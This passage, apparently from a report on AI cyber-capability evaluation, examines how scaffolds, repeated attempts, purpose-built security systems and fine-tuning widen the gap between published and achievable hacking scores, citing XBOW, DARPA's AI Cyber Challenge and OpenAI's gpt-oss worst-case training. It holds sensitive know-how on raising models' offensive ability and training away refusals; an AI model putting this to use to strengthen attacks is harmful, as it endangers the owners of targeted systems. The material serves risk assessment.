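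Scaffold gains are also hard to see on very hard tasks. On NYU CTF Bench, CTFAgent solved 18 of 200 challenges, compared with 8 in the benchmark's original paper. That is a rise of only 5 percentage points, from a scaffold that added 34 on InterCode. Cybench now leaves the newest models little room to improve. Irregular reports that the best scores there rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 has since reached 94%. An older model may still score in the middle of the range on Cybench, where a scaffold gain could show. For the newest models, testers need harder tasks, preferably private ones that they can reuse in a year.

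## Improvements that outsiders report after release

Re-tests of old models are rare because someone has to do them deliberately. Outsiders who use a new model often report on it within days, and some get much better results than the developer's assessment suggested. These reports are easy-to-obtain evidence about the elicitation gap, but they are hard to interpret because outsiders seldom use the developer's tasks and may not have the same version of the model.

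### Matching an outside result to a published one

An assessor should first establish exactly which model version the outsider used, at what reasoning setting, and whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives cyber results for users with access to Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, and not for the default product. A lower score from the default product would therefore not contradict those results.

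The tasks matter just as much. Ideally the outsider runs the developer's tasks. If those are private, the assessor can at least compare the two sets of tasks by type and difficulty. A competition rank isn't a success rate, and a model's success at finding flaws in websites is weak evidence of how it would score on cryptography puzzles.

Differences in the number of attempts are easy to overlook. OpenAI once gave its product ChatGPT agent 16 attempts at a simple cyber range, and all of them failed. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on that model, OpenAI allowed 30 attempts, and the agent succeeded once. If the true success rate was one in 30, there was about a 58% chance that all 16 attempts would fail. If an outsider had run the 30 attempts, people might have attributed the success to a better scaffold.

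The assessor should also ask what people did during the runs. They may have picked promising targets, restarted stalled runs, passed error messages back to the model or thrown out false findings. If the chosen attacker could do the same, the resulting gain still counts toward the elicitation gap, but it doesn't show that the agent can do more by itself.

The time between a model's release and an outsider's improvement helps show whether the developer could have found the improvement. A gain that appears within days probably relies on tools that already existed when the developer ran its tests, while one that appears a year later may rely on methods that nobody had then. The delay should be measured to the date of the result, which can be well before the date of the report.

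Finally, the assessor should note who benefits from the claim. A company that sells hacking agents benefits from impressive results, and a human tester who competes with those agents benefits from poor ones. Either motive is a reason to look for full records of the runs or an independent check, though neither makes a result false.

If the outside test and the published assessment differ only in elicitation, the difference between their scores is a measured elicitation gap. If they differ in other ways too, the outside result may still show that the assessment missed something, but not how much.

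### GPT-5 and XBOW

OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It had run the reasoning version of the model on more than 100 public CTFs, with 16 attempts at each, and calculated pass@12. GPT-5 did about as well as o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, which still had the best score on professional-level challenges. GPT-5 also had 30 attempts at each of five cyber ranges and solved none of them unaided. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach High, the level below Critical. It described the CTF results as likely lower bounds, because more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise them substantially.

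A much more dramatic account came eight days later from XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for flaws in a client's systems). In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, De Moor and Ziegler (2025) report results from running GPT-5 in the company's own platform, which has specialised tools, a team of agents and a central coordinator. The pass rate on an internal benchmark was 79%, compared with 55% for the mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models XBOW had used before. The median number of steps needed to craft an attack fell from 24 to 17. XBOW also repeated a short run against real systems whose owners invite such tests, and the agent broke into nearly twice as many as it had a week earlier with the older models.

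The doubling in the title matches only the result of the run against real systems. On the benchmark, the pass rate rose by a factor of 1.4, although the odds of success roughly tripled.

XBOW kept its platform the same and changed the model, so the 24-point rise is a model gain. None of the figures above measures an elicitation gap. That would require either GPT-5's score on XBOW's benchmark in OpenAI's scaffold or the XBOW platform's score on OpenAI's CTFs with the same number of attempts, and XBOW published neither. De Moor and Ziegler write that GPT-5 performs as expected in isolation, but they give no score for that setup.

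The two companies also compared GPT-5 with different models, OpenAI with o3 and XBOW with the Sonnet and Gemini mix. De Moor and Ziegler say little about o3, only that they didn't get much out of it and that GPT-5 was substantially more capable than any model they had used before. If they are right, XBOW's platform revealed a difference between GPT-5 and o3 that OpenAI's tests had missed.

The best support for this comes from OpenAI's own system card, which includes results from an outside tester, Pattern Labs. Pattern Labs found that GPT-5, with up to 50 turns per challenge, solved several challenges that o3 had failed and did better on those that both could solve. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones.

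OpenAI's tests may have missed the difference because GPT-5 stopped too soon. A smaller model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, outperformed GPT-5 on one of the ranges, solving the range in two of 30 unaided attempts. OpenAI thinks this is likely because GPT-5's runs were typically shorter. A smaller model outperforming a larger one from the same family is a reason to suspect weak elicitation.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that OpenAI ran its CTFs in one set-up for o3 and earlier models and in a refactored one from GPT-5 onwards. If the o3 score in the GPT-5 comparison came from the old set-up, the change could also have hidden some of the progress.

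OpenAI may still have put GPT-5 on the right side of its threshold, even though it missed this difference. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and de Moor and Ziegler say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment. But XBOW's result required no new method, because XBOW had demonstrated the same platform with older models just before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI could have learned of the difference before release by giving XBOW early access.

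XBOW's figures are hard to check because its benchmark is private, and they don't stay comparable over time. In one post, GPT-5 passed 79% of the cases, so it missed 21%, but Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, gives GPT-5's miss rate as 40%. The tasks or the limits on each attempt have presumably changed, so scores from the two posts shouldn't be compared directly.

### Other outsiders with GPT-5

Palisade Research, which ran the elicitation bounties, entered GPT-5 in three live CTFs. These events resemble OpenAI's tests more than XBOW's websites do, and their challenges were new. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the model came 25th of 368 active teams in the hardest event, just behind the team ranked third in the world. In the other two, it came 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518.

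People helped a little. They pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and showed ChatGPT the error message when its solution was wrong. An attacker could easily do the same. OpenAI's test scaffold also returned the output of each command, so this help may not have added much.

The three solutions that Reworr and colleagues describe in detail used GPT-5 Pro, which is GPT-5 with extra parallel computing at run time. OpenAI tested Pro on biology but gave no cyber results for it. Although Pro has a different product name, its extra computing counts as elicitation, and customers could buy it. Palisade's results therefore suggest that OpenAI's cyber figures understated what some customers could do. They don't show by how much, because Palisade reported ranks instead of success rates and did not enter o3 for comparison.

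Another outsider, a web security tester who blogs as strayvoltage, got almost nothing from GPT-5. In *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025*, strayvoltage (2025) describes running the model in Strix, an open-source hacking agent, against three deliberately vulnerable applications. GPT-5 found one flaw in 2.5 days, and only after the tester had shown it where to look. The test used nearly 7 million tokens, which cost $7.89. The tester calls the test unscientific and admits to a bias against AI, which threatens their job.

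The tester usually stopped a run once it had seemed stuck for 40 minutes, and could not tell whether the model or Strix was the cause. The runs are therefore poor evidence about GPT-5's limits. But they suggest that someone with a free tool and a few dollars could not have matched XBOW's results in 2025, so the elicitation gap for that actor may have been small.

### When the model changes under the same name

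An outsider is more likely to be misled when two models share a name than when one model has two names, as with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Someone who ran a new scaffold with the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview and compared the result with AISI's first report might have credited the scaffold with a gain that came entirely from the model. AISI warns that later versions of a model can meaningfully change estimates of its capabilities without any new release.

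The two versions of Mythos Preview caused this kind of confusion. Some people argued that the model was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, this was true of the early version, which some benchmark tests had used, but not of the stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April 2026. On Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Since the early version was close to GPT-5.5, someone who confused the two versions could mistake the difference between them for an elicitation gain worth roughly four months of progress.

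Scores can also differ by chance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of AISI's ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's figure as two of ten, and a later AISI post gives three. A newer version or a changed set-up might explain the rise, but chance alone could also produce it. If the success rate were constant at 20%, a model would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 38% of the time and at least three times about 32% of the time.

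Even Mythos Preview's rise from three completed attempts to six on the same range could be due to chance alone. If both versions succeeded 45% of the time, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. However, the success on Cooling Tower and AISI's stronger results overall make a real improvement much more likely.

Outsiders can guard against both problems by first running the developer's original set-up, as in a sweep. If that set-up already beats the published score, the outsider's scaffold did not cause that part of the improvement.

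### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, which are working attacks that use those vulnerabilities. Later evidence supports the claim about exploits more clearly.

Soon after the announcement, academics published ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs programs from websites. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code of its choice, on 21 of them. No other model reached that level on any flaw in the same scaffold. One other model reached it on two flaws, but only in a proprietary scaffold. That scaffold therefore raised the model's success rate by at most 5 percentage points, while Mythos Preview led by 51 points in the common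 scaffold. The result is only partly independent, because Anthropic ran the trials of its own models and the benchmark's creators then verified them.

XBOW's assessment was more mixed. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6 in XBOW's platform. XBOW's previous post reported that Opus 4.6 missed 18%. If the tasks were the same, Mythos Preview missed about 10%, which is also XBOW's figure for GPT-5.5. Based on estimated costs, XBOW could get better accuracy for less money by giving a different model more time. XBOW began working with Anthropic about two months before its 12 May post, so it may have tested the weaker early version.

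The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running those models.

In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier AI tools. This could mean that Anthropic overstated the advance, or that the earlier tools had left little to find.

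The disagreement over GPT-5 did not recur when GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026. OpenAI reported that the model solved 14 of 15 cyber ranges and had exhausted the company's CTFs. On the same day, XBOW reported that GPT-5.5 missed 10% of vulnerabilities, compared with 40% for GPT-5. XBOW had tested GPT-5.5 before release, so its result is an independent check on OpenAI's assessment, not a later improvement.

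Larger gains came later, from more attempts and better coordination. In August 2026, CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* reported XBOW's finding that cheaper models can overtake the best ones when given more time, an approach that had not worked six months earlier. It also described an Anthropic experiment with Mythos Preview and the newer Opus 4.8 on 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities with 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared information found 266 with 27 million, about three times as many per token. The article does not separate the two models' results, but the experiment suggests that testing single agents can miss much of what a group can do.

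### What developers say about their own elicitation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the general warning in the GPT-5 card almost word for word. Both describe their evaluations as a lower bound, because other prompts, further training, longer runs or different scaffolds could reveal more capability. In the 13 months between the two cards, OpenAI's rating of its best model rose from below High to Critical. The warning barely changed over that period, so readers can't use it to estimate how far the evaluations understate what the models can do.

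Statements about particular tests are more useful. For example, the GPT-5.5 card gives AISI's token limits and reports AISI's observation that scores were still rising when runs reached them. Readers therefore know that exceeding those limits is at least one way to get a higher score.

OpenAI reports running Astra's most demanding tests in the standard Codex scaffold, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the task). Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Human experts supervised but were not allowed to contribute ideas. A skilled team working with the model might therefore do better, but the published result doesn't show by how much.

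Anyone who relied only on Irregular's outside tests of Astra would have underestimated the model, because OpenAI, its developer, got more out of it. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's team had seen Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, which may explain part of the difference, though the targets also differed.

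OpenAI has retired the CTFs on which it compared GPT-5 with o3, because recent models solve nearly all of them. Four of the replacements are public, so outsiders can run the same tasks in their own scaffolds and directly measure the gap between their scores and OpenAI's. They can't measure a gap for Astra on ExploitBench because it already scores 100%. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated that score, since on one task Astra recalled a different known flaw and used it instead.

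## What purpose-built security systems show

Most of the scaffolds described so far are fairly small programs built around one model. Some teams instead spend months or years building a large system for a single security job, with language models as only one of its parts. XBOW's commercial platform is one example. Such systems can achieve results that an ordinary test scaffold misses, but some of their success comes from conventional software that needs no language model. An assessor using these results has to work out how much of that success to attribute to the model.

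### The parts of a cyber reasoning system

A cyber reasoning system is a large program that finds software flaws, and often repairs them, by itself. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code of seven such systems, all finalists in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The designs vary a lot but share four kinds of parts.

Conventional bug-finding programs do much of the searching. The most important are fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find crashes. Language models suggest promising inputs to the fuzzers, point out suspicious code, and write test inputs and repairs. Validators then run each test input to confirm that it triggers a flaw, and check that a repaired program still builds, passes its tests and no longer crashes. A coordinator divides machines and money among tasks, passes findings between the parts and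 removes duplicates.

Designers can tolerate a model that is often wrong because, with the validators, a false alarm results only in a failed run. They differ in how much they rely on the model. The team 42-b3yond-6ug used language models for bug-finding only in supporting roles, such as producing starting inputs for a fuzzer, while Theori let its agents direct most of the work.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

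Forty-two teams entered the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, and seven reached the finals in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in open-source programs written in C and Java.

To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it, for example by crashing the program. Such an input is well short of a working attack, and repairs earned more points than discoveries. The finals therefore tested only part of what an attacker needs.

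Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinals a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The models, systems, tasks and rules all changed in between, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from better models.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 repairs, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 repairs. The teams then competed for bonus prizes by running their systems on important open-source software. By March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

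The total of 54 combines the results of seven systems. The available evidence on two of the teams suggests that neither came close to it alone. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fourth-placed team found 28 flaws, including six real ones, and repaired 14. The winner, Team Atlanta, found 29 of the 40 flaws planted in C programs.

The final ranking is a poor guide to technical ability. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and second-placed Trail of Bits 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped making progress partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team lost most of its repair points to a bug in its submission software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a plain fuzzer and a simple repair agent, run reliably,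 would have finished in the top three.

### What the results cost

DARPA puts the average cost per task at about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one success, which can be a triggering input, a repair, a correct judgement on a bug report or a bundle linking several of these. It also puts the teams' total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models.

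At $152 each, that money would have paid for about 2,360 successes, so the average must include many successes on the same flaws or leave out some of the spending. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,650 per flaw. This overstates the cost of discovery alone, because the money also paid for repairs, work on the real flaws, and overlapping work by seven teams.

*ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's report on its winning system, puts the team's spending at $103,300, including $29,400 on language models, and Trail of Bits' spending at $39,600. Team Atlanta paid about $263 per point, and Trail of Bits paid $181, which Trail of Bits (2025) calls remarkably efficient. But a system that stops partway also stops spending, so the comparison doesn't show that the cheaper design was better.

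None of these figures includes the engineers' time over two years, which probably cost far more than running the systems for six days.

### Removing the language model

Researchers often measure what a part contributes by removing it and running the rest of the system on the same tasks. For the language model, the calculation is:

model's contribution = flaws found by the full system − flaws found without the model

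Suppose a system finds 50 flaws. If it would still find 45 without its language model, releasing the model helps an attacker very little, because they could already run the other parts. If it would find only 5, nearly all of the result depends on the model. The published result is 50 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires testing the system with the model removed.

Nobody has run this test on the finalists' systems. Zhang and colleagues say that the most accurate method would be to move all the teams' techniques onto one platform and measure each of them there, but they judged this too expensive. They ran a simpler experiment instead. They took a conventional fuzzer with no language model, pointed it at the right part of each program and let it run for up to six hours, three times over. They then compared its findings with the teams':

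| Language | Planted flaws | Fuzzer alone found | Only the teams found | Nobody found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

More than half of the flaws could be found without a language model. The fuzzer found three-quarters of the flaws in C programs but only 17% of those in Java, where programs usually require inputs to follow stricter rules before processing them.

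The 22 flaws that only the teams found are a rough estimate of what the language models added. This may be too high, because some teams had also improved their fuzzers, and a longer run of the fuzzer alone might have found more. But three teams used mostly standard fuzzers plus language models, and each found several flaws that the fuzzer alone had missed. For 15 of the 22 flaws, the organisers had given the systems a recent change to the code that contained the flaw, which narrowed down where to look.

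The closest thing to a real removal test comes from the fourth-placed team's next system. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, ran it on the 40 C flaws from the finals, 12 of which they classed as hard, and then removed one part at a time:

| Set-up | Found, of 40 | Hard flaws found, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36 | 9 |
| Without the background fuzzer | 35 | 8 |
| Without tools that show what the program did when run | 28 | 1 |
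| Without the model-guided fuzzer | 19 | 0 |

In the last row, a language model still supplied starting inputs for the background fuzzer, so the test was not entirely model-free. Even so, without the model-guided part, the system found 17 fewer flaws and none of the hard ones the full system had found.

The 17 depends heavily on how good the remaining fuzzer was. Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer found 30 of the same 40 flaws without a model, and V2's advantage over it is only six. Their fuzzer had up to six hours in each of three runs, whereas V2 had a limit of two or four hours per challenge, so some of the difference between the two fuzzers' results is probably due to computing time. To avoid giving the model too much credit, a removal test should give the remaining parts at least as much time and money as the full system had, including what it would have spent on the model.

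Removal tests can also make a useful part look worthless. Without its background fuzzer, V2 found just one fewer flaw, but it took about twice as long to find flaws in the challenges that included a code change. The model-guided part could find most of the same flaws, only more slowly. A removal test measures only what the rest of the system can't replace, so the losses from separate removals don't add up to the full score.

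### Removing the engineering

Measuring the elicitation gap requires the opposite comparison, which keeps the model and removes the purpose-built system. Sheng and colleagues gave the 40 C flaws to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, with up to two hours of human guidance on each. Claude Code found 26. V2, which used Opus 4.5 and two smaller models from the same family, found 36 without guidance, at an average of about $45 per challenge.

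The gap of ten flaws, or 25 percentage points, is good evidence that the engineering helped. The advantage may not carry over to new software, because V2's creators had competed in the finals with its predecessor and knew what kinds of challenges to expect. They also told both V2 and Claude Code which fuzzer to use for each flaw. The finalists had to work that out themselves, with older models and while running dozens of challenges at once, so V2's lead over Team Atlanta's 29 doesn't mean much.

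An ordinary coding agent did surprisingly well at repairing the flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code an input that triggered each flaw and let it try three times. It correctly repaired 33 of the 63, at a total cost of about $120 in model fees. The seven finalists' systems together repaired 43. They fixed 16 flaws that neither Claude Code nor a second simple agent could, but failed on nine that at least one of those two agents had fixed.

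The engineering did make the repairs more trustworthy. Experts found that 38% of Claude Code's repairs that passed every automatic check were wrong. Of the submitted repairs, 16% of Team Atlanta's and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. A tester who relied on the automatic checks alone would have overstated Claude Code's ability.

Even a clean comparison of this kind doesn't always measure the gap for a single model. The finalists used models from several companies, and about 94% of their model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their results show what mid-2025 models could do together, so an assessor can't add the difference to any one model's published score.

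### Combining several scaffolds

Running several existing scaffolds together takes less work than building one elaborate system. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of combination is the best scaffold for cybersecurity. They tested it on 33 Cybench tasks, using one model, alias2-mini, and the same time limit per task for every scaffold.

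| Set-up | Solved, of 33 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| GCAI, a minimal scaffold | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| All four at once, working separately | 17 | $7,322 |
| All four at once, sharing notes | 19 | $5,480 |

With shared notes, the combination solved four more tasks than Claude Code or Codex, which tied as the best single scaffolds, a gain of 12 percentage points. The paper describes the combination's cost as comparable, which is true relative to Claude Code. But Codex cost a third as much as Claude Code, and relative to Codex, the combination cost about $940 more for each extra task solved.

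Three runs of Codex would have cost slightly less than the combination, but the study ran each scaffold only once per task, so it can't separate the benefit of different scaffolds from that of more attempts. Retrying may not have helped much, since the same model solved only 16 of these tasks in earlier tests that allowed three attempts, though under different limits.

A difference of four tasks is also small. Even if the combination had solved all 15 tasks that a single scaffold solved, plus four more, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight if each were equally likely to be a gain or a loss.

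The details make the benefit of sharing notes look even weaker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list five tasks that the scaffolds solved with shared notes but not when they worked separately. CAI, which never read or wrote notes, solved three of the five, so those three are most likely due to chance. The totals are also inconsistent. The paper reports 17 tasks solved separately and 19 with shared notes, but it lists five tasks gained and only one lost, which would make 21. An appendix table shows the four scaffolds solving 29 different tasks in their individual runs, compared with 17 in the main results. The higher figure may come from an earlier run, because the main results were produced after a fix to the anti-cheating measures.

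Seven of the paper's eight authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and developed CAI, the scaffold that did well in Palisade's competitions. The firm benefits if customers believe that better orchestration can make up for a mid-range model. To their credit, the authors published CAI's poor individual score, but it would be worth having an independent team repeat the experiment with a stronger model and several runs of each scaffold.

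### AISLE's claim about small models

AISLE, a security company, claimed in 2026 that small open-weight models in an engineered pipeline match frontier models on some security tasks. If this holds for whole attacks, the pipeline accounts for most of the performance, and restricting access to the best models protects people less than the published scores suggest. The main objection is that the small models started with much of the search already done.

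The objection matters because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them contain a flaw. Two models each recognise nine of the ten when shown those functions, but one also raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless functions and the other on 10%. Across the whole program, that is about 100 false alarms for the first model and about 1,000 for the second. The two models would still score the same on a test that contains only flawed functions.

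A good pipeline can make up for some of a model's false alarms. V2's models reported 1,277 suspected flaws, including duplicates. A model then checked these and passed only 96, which the system tried to trigger. If a system can confirm suspicions automatically and with little effort, a small model that raises many false alarms may still be good enough. Narrowing the search is then a legitimate part of the system, as long as the system does it without knowing the answer. A person who knows about a public flaw can pick out the right function for the model, but an attacker looking for new flaws can't do this.

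A fair test of AISLE's claim would run the pipeline on a whole program without hints, once with the small model and once with a frontier model, and compare confirmed flaws, false alarms and total cost. A third run with no language model would show whether either model contributed much. Small models' matching scores on preselected code are good evidence that they can analyse a flaw once somebody has located it, but weak evidence that they can find one.

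### Which attackers these results apply to

A purpose-built system's result is a lower bound on what a skilled, well-funded team can achieve, because another team might build something better. Such a system also takes months of engineering, in addition to its running costs. Team Atlanta's $103,300 would be well within the $1 million that RAND's scheme allows a skilled team, but its two years of development are harder to fit into that scheme. Development may be getting easier, though. The fourth-placed team was among the smallest in the finals, and AI wrote over 90% of its code.

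A purpose-built system's result shows what the whole system can do. An assessor shouldn't count it as the model's own ability unless someone has also run the system without the model, and run the same model in the published scaffold.

These results do not measure what a novice gets from the model. A test with a tool the novice could use is a better guide. One example is GPT-5's competition entries, for which Reworr and colleagues wrote little more than a generic prompt of a few sentences.

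When a team publishes its system, less skilled attackers can gain access to it too. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release theirs as open-source software, so later users don't have to repeat the engineering. Zhang and colleagues warn that the systems are still hard to adopt, because the teams designed them for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge. Once someone adapts one to run cheaply on a single machine, assessors should include it in their estimates for less skilled attackers as well.

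## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a test of the upper limit

All the methods so far leave the model's parameters, or weights, unchanged, except Wei and colleagues' self-training on 33 successful runs. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a chosen kind of task. A developer that plans to publish the weights can fine-tune the model first to see how much better at hacking others could make it.

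### Why a trained score is still an estimate

Prompts and scaffolds can only draw on what a model has already learned. Training can also teach it new skills, make it reliable at something it rarely gets right, and stop it from refusing. An attacker with the weights can combine training with the methods open to other users, such as building a better scaffold and giving the model many attempts.

Two common ways to train an agent are imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce successful runs, often produced by a stronger "teacher" model, and this tends to bring it towards the teacher's level. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and the training makes whatever led to success more likely. This requires no teacher, but the model must succeed sometimes, because a pass-or-fail verifier gives it nothing to learn from when every attempt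 at a task fails.

The trained score is still a lower bound, because a tester can try only a few of the datasets, training methods and scaffolds that an attacker could use, and another dataset might have worked much better.

Training can make a large remaining gap less likely, by the same reasoning as in Redwood's example of the contractors and the lone-wolf terrorists. If a developer's own specialists gain little with a large budget, a less skilled group with similar data will probably gain little too. This is a judgement about two groups of people, and it depends on the budget, because an attacker with unlimited money could train a new model from scratch and would hardly need the published weights.

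### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed a technically skilled adversary who can collect training data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot build an equally good model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods, so they were probably better at training models than most attackers.

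For the cyber part, the model trained on 264 CTFs with a command line and a web browser. The team blocked websites that contained solutions. To decide when to stop training, the team used Cybench, minus the tasks that overlapped with its other sets. It held out a set of professional-level CTFs for the final score.

The score on the professional CTFs rose by less than the margin of error. It stayed below the score of o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High level. On five cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

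Wallace and colleagues then trained gpt-oss to imitate successful runs by a precursor of o3. They also had the model propose several next actions and pick the best. No method added more than four percentage points.

They also estimated what repeated attempts could achieve, by fitting this curve to the pass@k results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α describes how much each retry helps. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but the model tends to repeat its failures if α is lower. On this curve, the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional CTFs.

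To see how much α matters, suppose that p is 10%, a value chosen only for illustration. Independent attempts would then reach 75% after about 14 tries. For it to take 367 tries, α would have to be about 0.44.

This curve, like Wei and colleagues', assumes that the model would eventually solve everything, and Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive. They add that this many attempts may be feasible on a copy of open-source code, but probably not on a live system.

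### Why OpenAI's training added so little

The same approach worked much better in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and had a browser. Neither helped in the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss had never refused them, and the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw were due to poor general agent skills. gpt-oss wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up too soon. Since it already had extensive training as a general agent, they were not surprised that training on security tasks added little.

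This explanation is plausible but less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that mishandles its tools or gives up early may need only a better scaffold. Turtayev and colleagues' work on InterCode-CTF shows how much a better scaffold can improve performance. Wallace and colleagues list the simplicity of OpenAI's scaffolds among the study's limits and point to earlier work in which more elaborate ones improved performance. Their result therefore shows that training added little in a simple scaffold, but leaves open what a trained model could do in a good one.

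They also admit that their training data was small and incomplete. It covered cryptography well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.

METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the seven that concerned elicitation, including all four that METR considered urgent. The review makes it less likely that the team missed something easy. But OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, so the review does not show what a longer effort would find.

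### Three projects with larger gains

Other researchers have raised open-weight models' cyber scores substantially through training. Two of the projects come from largely the same team, which included researchers at Amazon. In the first, Zhuo and colleagues created Cyber-Zero, a method that needs no working copies of the training challenges. They generated 9,464 simulated runs in which one copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 played the person solving a CTF and another imitated the computer's responses using a published solution.

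For the second, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues built working copies of 658 old challenges (*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, 2025). Two open-weight teacher models attempted them, and the team kept 486 successful runs for training. Both projects trained the same three Qwen3 models by imitation.

The third project, *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026), is much larger and more recent. It trained three newer Qwen models, also by imitation, on 164,269 runs covering ordinary programming, known software flaws, CTFs, the Linux kernel and hardware devices. The main test was CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that each require the agent to produce an input that triggers a known flaw in real software.

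| Project | Starting models | Training data | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's study | gpt-oss-120b | 264 CTFs | Professional CTFs | Below o3 | Slightly higher, within error |
| Cyber-Zero | Qwen3 8B, 14B, 32B | 9,464 simulated runs | 323 tasks from three CTF sets | 13.3%, 20.1%, 22.0% | 23.2%, 29.1%, 33.4% |
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3 8B, 14B, 32B | 486 real runs | The same 323 tasks | 13.3%, 20.1%, 22.0% | 18.9%, 25.7%, 31.9% |
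| Feyospace-v1 | Qwen3.6-35B, Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.8-27B | 164,269 runs | CyberGym | 9.8%, 29.1%, 54.5% | 51.3%, 50.1%, 63.2% |
| Feyospace-v1 | The same three | The same runs | Three pooled CTF sets | 33.2%, 28.3%, 45.5% | 46.2%, 40.1%, 52.2% |

CTF-Dojo's largest gain was for its 32B model, whose score rose by the equivalent of 32 tasks. Of those, 16 were easy tasks from InterCode-CTF. On the professional tasks in Cybench, the model went from solving 2 of 40 to solving 7.

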